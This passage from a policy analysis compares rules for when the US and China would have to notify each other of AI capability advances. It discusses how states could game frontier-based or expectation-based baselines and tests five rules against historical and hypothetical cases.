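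Other writers would prefer to make a surprise less frightening. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces the danger to the expectation that the first state to build artificial general intelligence will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, and it also recommends greater resilience. A state that expected to cope with coming second would have less reason to attack when it received a notice, so its rival could send one more safely.

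### How states could game either baseline

A state could escape a duty to notify based on its rival's expectations by raising those expectations. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev raised American expectations, for other reasons, in October 1957, when he claimed that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had four, as Emery-Xu and colleagues recount. Under a duty triggered by American surprise, Moscow could have built dozens more missiles without having to report any.

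Boasting can also backfire. Emery-Xu and colleagues blame the exaggerated estimates for a rapid American build-up and suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented it by credibly sharing the truth. Their own figures cast some doubt on this, because most of the build-up came after the Americans knew they were ahead. The United States had 40 such missiles in 1961, when it discovered its mistake, and had produced more than 1,000 by 1965.

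An AI developer could boast of excellent results from a model it had not released. If foreign analysts believed the claim, they would raise their forecasts, and a later model with the same results would not surprise them. If they dismissed the claim, the developer's government could still argue that it had given them fair warning.

Releasing a model in small steps would have a similar effect. Suppose a foreign government expects a laboratory's next model to score 50, and the treaty sets the cut-off 8 points higher, at 58. The laboratory already has a model that scores 70, but first releases a weaker version that scores 57. If the government then expects 57, the cut-off rises to 65, and the laboratory can release a version that scores 64. The cut-off rises again, to 72, and the laboratory can release the original model without triggering a notice, even though it scores 20 points above the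 first forecast.

A treaty could prevent this by applying the cut-off as soon as the laboratory measured the score of 70, before any release. But the receiving state would then need a way to learn about tests inside a foreign laboratory. Developers could also avoid knowing the score by postponing the test.

The frontier baseline is harder to manipulate through a rival's beliefs, but states could still dispute the facts. Measuring gains from the last reported model would keep a state from avoiding notification through a series of small gains. But a state that did not want to report a record could still cite an unverified foreign announcement as proof that the frontier was already higher, or choose test conditions that kept its own score down. OpenAI's o3 scored about 12 points higher on ARC-AGI at its highest computing setting than at the standard one, so a state could have reported it as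 above or below any threshold between the two scores.

Governments could abuse either baseline by reporting too much. A state could bury one important notice among dozens about minor improvements, and officials in the receiving state might not recognise it until too late. It could also exaggerate a real gain to look stronger in negotiations. If the developer later released the model, outsiders could test it and discover a false claim about the frontier. They could check a claim about what a government had expected only if it had written down its forecast at the time and was willing to share it.

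## Which observer an AI notification duty should follow

The right baseline depends on what a notice is for. According to EconoTimes, Bessent said the US–China dialogue was meant to manage shared risks and avoid misunderstandings. A negotiator who cares mostly about risks has reason to prefer the world frontier as the baseline, while one who cares mostly about misunderstandings has reason to prefer the receiving state's expectations. However, each argument has a weak premise.

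### The argument from danger

1. A notification duty exists to warn the receiving state of danger.
2. The danger of an AI system depends on what it can do.
3. A system that passes the frontier can do things that no earlier system could.
4. A state should therefore give notice when one of its systems passes the frontier, whatever anyone expected.

Several proposals start from the first premise. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggested that the two governments begin with misuse by non-state actors, such as cyberattacks and biological misuse. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposed that American developers report AI capabilities with both peaceful and harmful uses, to give defenders early warning.

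Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that some incidents should be escalated before anyone has confirmed harm, if there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single actor can see both the risk and the harm. A laboratory that measures a record hacking skill may be in a similar position, since it can't see which foreign systems are vulnerable. But their proposal covers incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, and an orderly test result would not trigger escalation.

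The second premise does not account for who holds the system. Suppose an American company builds a powerful hacking model and gives it only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Six months later, a Chinese company publishes the weights of an equally capable model. The frontier has not moved, but criminals can now run the Chinese model on their own computers and remove its safeguards. Bessent told Axios that the Chinese "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are", as quoted in The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*. Whether or not he was right about Chinese opinion, he was worried about models that were probably behind the best American ones.

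A defender of the frontier baseline could argue that a weaker model adds little danger if attackers can already use a better one. That is a good argument when the better model is on general release, but it fails when that model is secret or restricted, because the danger depends on the best system attackers can obtain.

The premise also leaves out the difference between a state's own companies and its rival's. American companies usually set the frontier, so the first Chinese system with a given skill may threaten the United States more than the American system that had it first. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that export controls only postpone the day when China has very powerful AI, even if Chinese AI never equals American AI. If so, China could acquire dangerous capabilities for years without advancing the frontier, and a duty based on the frontier would never require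 it to report one.

Even if the second premise were true, it would be a better argument for using a fixed level of capability as the baseline than for using the frontier. A model that can shut down a hospital's computers can do so even if four others are stronger, and a model that sets a new capability record may add almost no danger. The premise would therefore favor a list of dangerous skills, each with its own threshold. But according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), the thresholds that developers publish differ substantially, and nobody has a reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one.

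### The argument from misjudgement

1. A notification duty exists to keep the receiving state from misjudging the notifying state.
2. A misjudgement is a false belief held by the receiving state.
3. A gain that the receiving state did not expect exposes a false belief.
4. A state should therefore give notice of gains that exceed the receiving state's expectations, wherever the frontier is.

American and Chinese officials have both expressed the concern behind this argument. Bessent said the proposed alert system was about "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, according to Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes a 2021 Chinese position paper warning of "strategic miscalculation" from military AI. She sees the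 new channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and so less likely to escalate by accident.

Secrecy is the main practical obstacle, since the notifying state cannot see its rival's classified forecast. Gomez and colleagues found that a threshold cannot work if it requires data that no actor holds. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, add that trigger designers must establish who has which information at each stage. Both works concern incidents, but a trigger based on a rival's forecast has the same defect.

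Publication causes a different problem. R1 surprised many American officials even though DeepSeek had released a preview two months earlier. A notice could have corrected their beliefs only by pointing them to information that was already public. Negotiators might therefore exempt published results, but then a company could satisfy the duty with a technical paper that no foreign official would notice. It would be better to let the notifying state send the other government a copy of the publication, which would take almost no effort and reveal nothing new.

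The third premise is also too simple. A sound forecast with a 5 per cent cut-off will be exceeded about one time in twenty, so an unexpected gain need not mean the forecast was wrong. Some serious misjudgements involve no unexpected gain. Melanie Sisson of Brookings warned that a country under attack by an autonomous system might struggle to tell an accident from an order, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. That country's officials could have forecast the system's skills perfectly and still misread the attack. The argument also leaves out overestimates, such as the American belief in hundreds of Soviet missiles.

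### Is it fair to burden the state that others underestimate?

Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory each have a system that scores 60 on a hacking test in the same week. The US cut-off for Chinese laboratories is 50, and China's cut-off for American ones is 70. If the receiving state's expectations are the baseline, China must report its score and the United States need not, although the two systems are equally capable.

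Public statements suggest that the burden would often fall this way. In September 2026 Trump said that the United States led China "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's general index, that is a lead of 14 to 21 points. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was only about 9 points behind the record in April, so a Chinese model similarly close to the record would have beaten a forecast based on Trump's claim. A typical American record would not have surprised anyone in Beijing who believed him. Classified forecasts may be less confident than Trump's remarks to reporters.

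China would have an objection to such a duty. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, recommend that any channel give neither side an "asymmetric advantage". They think each government is less likely to demand concessions for taking part if both believe they benefit.

The best reply is that the duty treats both states alike, because each must correct the other's mistaken expectations of it. Disease reporting already works similarly, since the number of dengue cases that requires a notice differs from city to city. The burden should also shrink as the receiving state learns from each notice. The underestimated state benefits from sending notices if its rival might otherwise discover a hidden project and attack it. A frontier baseline is no more even-handed, since the United States would have sent 17 notices under it and China none.

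This reply is persuasive only if the receiving state cannot manipulate the baseline. A government that neglected to study its rival, or understated its forecasts, would receive more notices and add to the rival's burden, whereas a city cannot make its neighbour report more dengue by neglecting to study the disease. The unequal burden is easier to defend if the receiving state does not set the baseline alone.

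### Five possible rules

The comparison that follows is original analysis, although some of the rules resemble published proposals. They differ in when a state must give notice:

- own expectations: when a gain exceeds the notifying government's forecast for the developer;
- receiving state's expectations: when a gain exceeds the receiving government's forecast for the developer;
- shared baseline: when a gain exceeds a forecast for that country's best system, which both governments publish or a technical body keeps;
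- right to ask: when a state that suspects an advance requests an explanation;
- list: whenever a listed act or record occurs, whatever anyone expected.

Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, suggested a short list of acts that included major training runs and the deployment of new military systems that use AI. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, combine notification procedures with consultation after an incident, when a worried state could ask questions. Karson and Koh's channel would be voluntary and limited to incidents, so it matches none of the five.

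The proposals closest to a shared baseline are plans for technical cooperation. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects expert bodies in the two countries to set up channels for evaluating AI, as part of a process lasting at least one to two years. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* favours regular exchanges between specialists over bargaining. Neither proposes a joint forecast, but agreeing on tests would be the hardest step towards one.

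### The rules applied to six cases

Five of the cases are real. The routine record is OpenAI's o3-pro, which raised the general index by only 0.45 points in June 2025. In the invented case, a Chinese laboratory secretly builds a system equal to the best American one. The US government had thought the laboratory was 12 months behind, while the Chinese government had followed the project throughout.

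The comparison assumes that each rule was in force at the time and that the forecasts use a 95th percentile cut-off. The list contains nuclear tests, satellite launches, records on agreed AI tests and training runs of more than 10^25 operations. The entries show whether a rule would have required a notice or an answer, not whether the state would have complied.

| Case | Own expectations | Receiving state's expectations | Shared baseline | Right to ask | List |
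|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 | Unknown | Probably | Probably | Yes, from November 2024 | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Possibly | Unknown | Unknown | Only once a rival had heard of it | Probably |
| Routine record (o3-pro) | No | No | No | Yes, but with little reason to ask | Yes |
| Soviet atomic test, 1949 | No | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Sputnik, 1957 | No | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
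| Invented secret system | No | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on the training run |

R1's first entry is unknown because there is no public record of what Beijing expected from DeepSeek. The second is only "probably" because OpenAI had warned some American officials to expect a competitor at about that time. Under the shared baseline, R1 would probably have exceeded a forecast for China, because its gain over V3 was more than a year's progress at the rate seen before reasoning models. But forecasters who had studied the November preview might have set a higher cut-off. The list would have missed R1, because R1 set no record and probably used less than the listed amount of computation.

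Mythos may have surprised the US government. Karson and Koh write that its limited release appears to have changed the Trump administration's approach and led to an executive order on frontier models. But the administration may have foreseen the model's abilities and waited for public evidence before acting. Karson and Koh also write that Mythos was a significant concern for Chinese counterparts, which doesn't establish that it surprised them. Mythos has no score on the general index, and nobody had agreed on a forecast of hacking skill that might have shown whether either side was surprised.

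The list would probably have covered Mythos's training run, since GPT-4 had already exceeded the listed amount of computation in 2023. But if notice was due when training began, Beijing would have learned only that Anthropic was building a large model, not how well it could find software flaws. Notice triggered by a listed hacking test would have given Beijing more information, but at a later date.

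The entry for o3-pro under the list would change to "no" if the treaty required a record to beat the last reported one by 2 points. This requirement would remove a useless notice, but it would also remove one or two borderline ones.

The Soviet government knew about its own test in 1949, so only Washington was surprised. A joint American and British forecast would also have put the date too late. A body with Soviet members might have done better, but only if those members were willing to reveal the programme. Washington could have asked about the bomb because it already knew the Soviet Union was working on one, and the "yes" in that column means only that Stalin would have been obliged to answer.

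Whether Sputnik would have required a notice depends on which Americans' expectations count as those of the United States. Judged against the March 1957 intelligence estimate, the launch was no surprise, but a duty based on Congress's expectations might well have required a notice. A shared forecast would probably have allowed for a launch in 1957, because Moscow had announced its satellite plans. Asking would have been most useful for learning the exact date.

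The secret system surprises Washington unless its forecast was extremely uncertain. If the forecast follows a normal distribution, the standard deviation would have to exceed about 7 months before a lag of zero fell within the cut-off:

12 / 1.645 = 7.3 months

A shared forecast could draw only on published results, so it too would miss the project's progress, and the system would exceed the cut-off and require a notice. Nobody outside China suspects anything, so the right to ask is useless. Inclusion on the list depends on computation, so a strong Chinese system could stay off it, as DeepSeek's V4-Pro probably would have.

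The receiving-state and shared-baseline columns are very similar, so a treaty that replaced the secret forecast with a shared one would lose little in these cases.

### When a state claims that no notice was due

A rule based on a state's own expectations is the easiest to evade, because a government can always claim that it foresaw the result, and other governments cannot search its files. The rule would also reward a government for not making forecasts. But it could cover an unforeseen capability that foreign observers had no way of suspecting. A developer's surprise at its own model is also useful evidence that its tests or its understanding are poor.

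*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a similar loophole in a proposed duty to inform legislatures about offensive military AI. The duty would begin when the government made a certain finding, so the government could avoid it by never making that finding. The paper concludes that the notification requirement cannot close this loophole by itself. It proposes that notice be due when the government authorises an operation, and points to a Canadian model in which the government must give reasons for relying on an exclusion.

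An AI treaty could copy this by tying the duty to an act with a date. At the end of every listed training run, a state would test the model and declare whether it was above or below the shared baseline. Staying silent would then breach the treaty, and a later release might expose a false declaration of "below". The secret system would still escape the duty if its training run was too small to be listed, or if the state hid the run as well as the result.

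### Combining the rules

Negotiators could require a notice only when a gain is both a record and a surprise to the receiving state. This would keep notices few, but it would have covered at most one of the six cases, Mythos. R1, the Soviet bomb and the secret system did not pass the frontier, and o3-pro and Sputnik were not surprises. A duty covering any gain that is either a record or a surprise would probably have covered all six, including o3-pro, for which a notice would have been useless.

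The cost in false alarms depends on which records and forecasts the treaty includes. Records on the general index alone would have produced about seven notices a year since early 2024. If separate indices for three skills set records just as often, and on different dates, the total would be about 22. A shared baseline would require far fewer. With a forecast for each of two countries, three skills and four quarters, there would be 24 forecasts a year. If these were sound, results would exceed the 95th percentile at most 1.2 times a year on average:

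2 × 3 × 4 × 0.05 = 1.2

Gomez and colleagues offer some support for preferring a forecast to a count of records. They warn that escalation becomes meaningless if a trigger is always active, and they recommend watching for abnormal changes in the rate or severity of harm. They had continuing harms in mind, such as psychological damage to users, but officials face much the same problem when AI records are frequent.

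Some risks may justify extra false alarms. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that a government-led project should require reports well before a model becomes unacceptably dangerous, to leave a buffer. Lowering the shared cut-off from the 95th to the 80th percentile would create such a buffer, but it would also raise the expected number of notices from 1.2 to 4.8 a year. An unnecessary report takes up some staff time within a single project, and between rivals it also gives away information.

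How much information a notice reveals depends on what it must include. Trump said of the American lead, "I'm not looking to open it up", and he would probably reject a duty to send full test results. A one-word declaration of "above" reveals much less, but the receiving state may not believe it or know how to respond. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* leaves open what defenders would need to know and how to tell them without exposing trade secrets. For a hacking skill, naming the types of software at risk might be enough for defenders to start checking for flaws, without a description of how the model finds them.

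A shared baseline would also be hard to update after a state confidentially reported a result. Suppose the cut-off for China is 60 and Beijing confidentially reports a system that scores 68. If the technical body raises its published forecast, anyone can infer that China has made an advance. If it leaves the forecast unchanged, every later Chinese system above 60 requires another notice, even if it is no better than the first. Two governments could avoid this by keeping a confidential version of the baseline, but other countries would then be using a published figure that both governments knew was wrong.

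Adding a right to ask would cause few false alarms, because the worried state would have to choose its questions. It would work better alongside a list, since a notice of a large training run would give that state something specific to ask about. But questions can also reveal information. If Washington asked about an unannounced model in Hangzhou, Beijing would learn that American intelligence had heard of it. A state could also spy by sending dozens of requests, though a yearly limit would discourage this.

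Because of these drawbacks, the two governments could begin with a list of training runs and a right to ask questions, neither of which requires an agreed forecast. Meanwhile, their experts could publish a trial forecast that imposed no obligations, and check after a year or two how many models had exceeded it.
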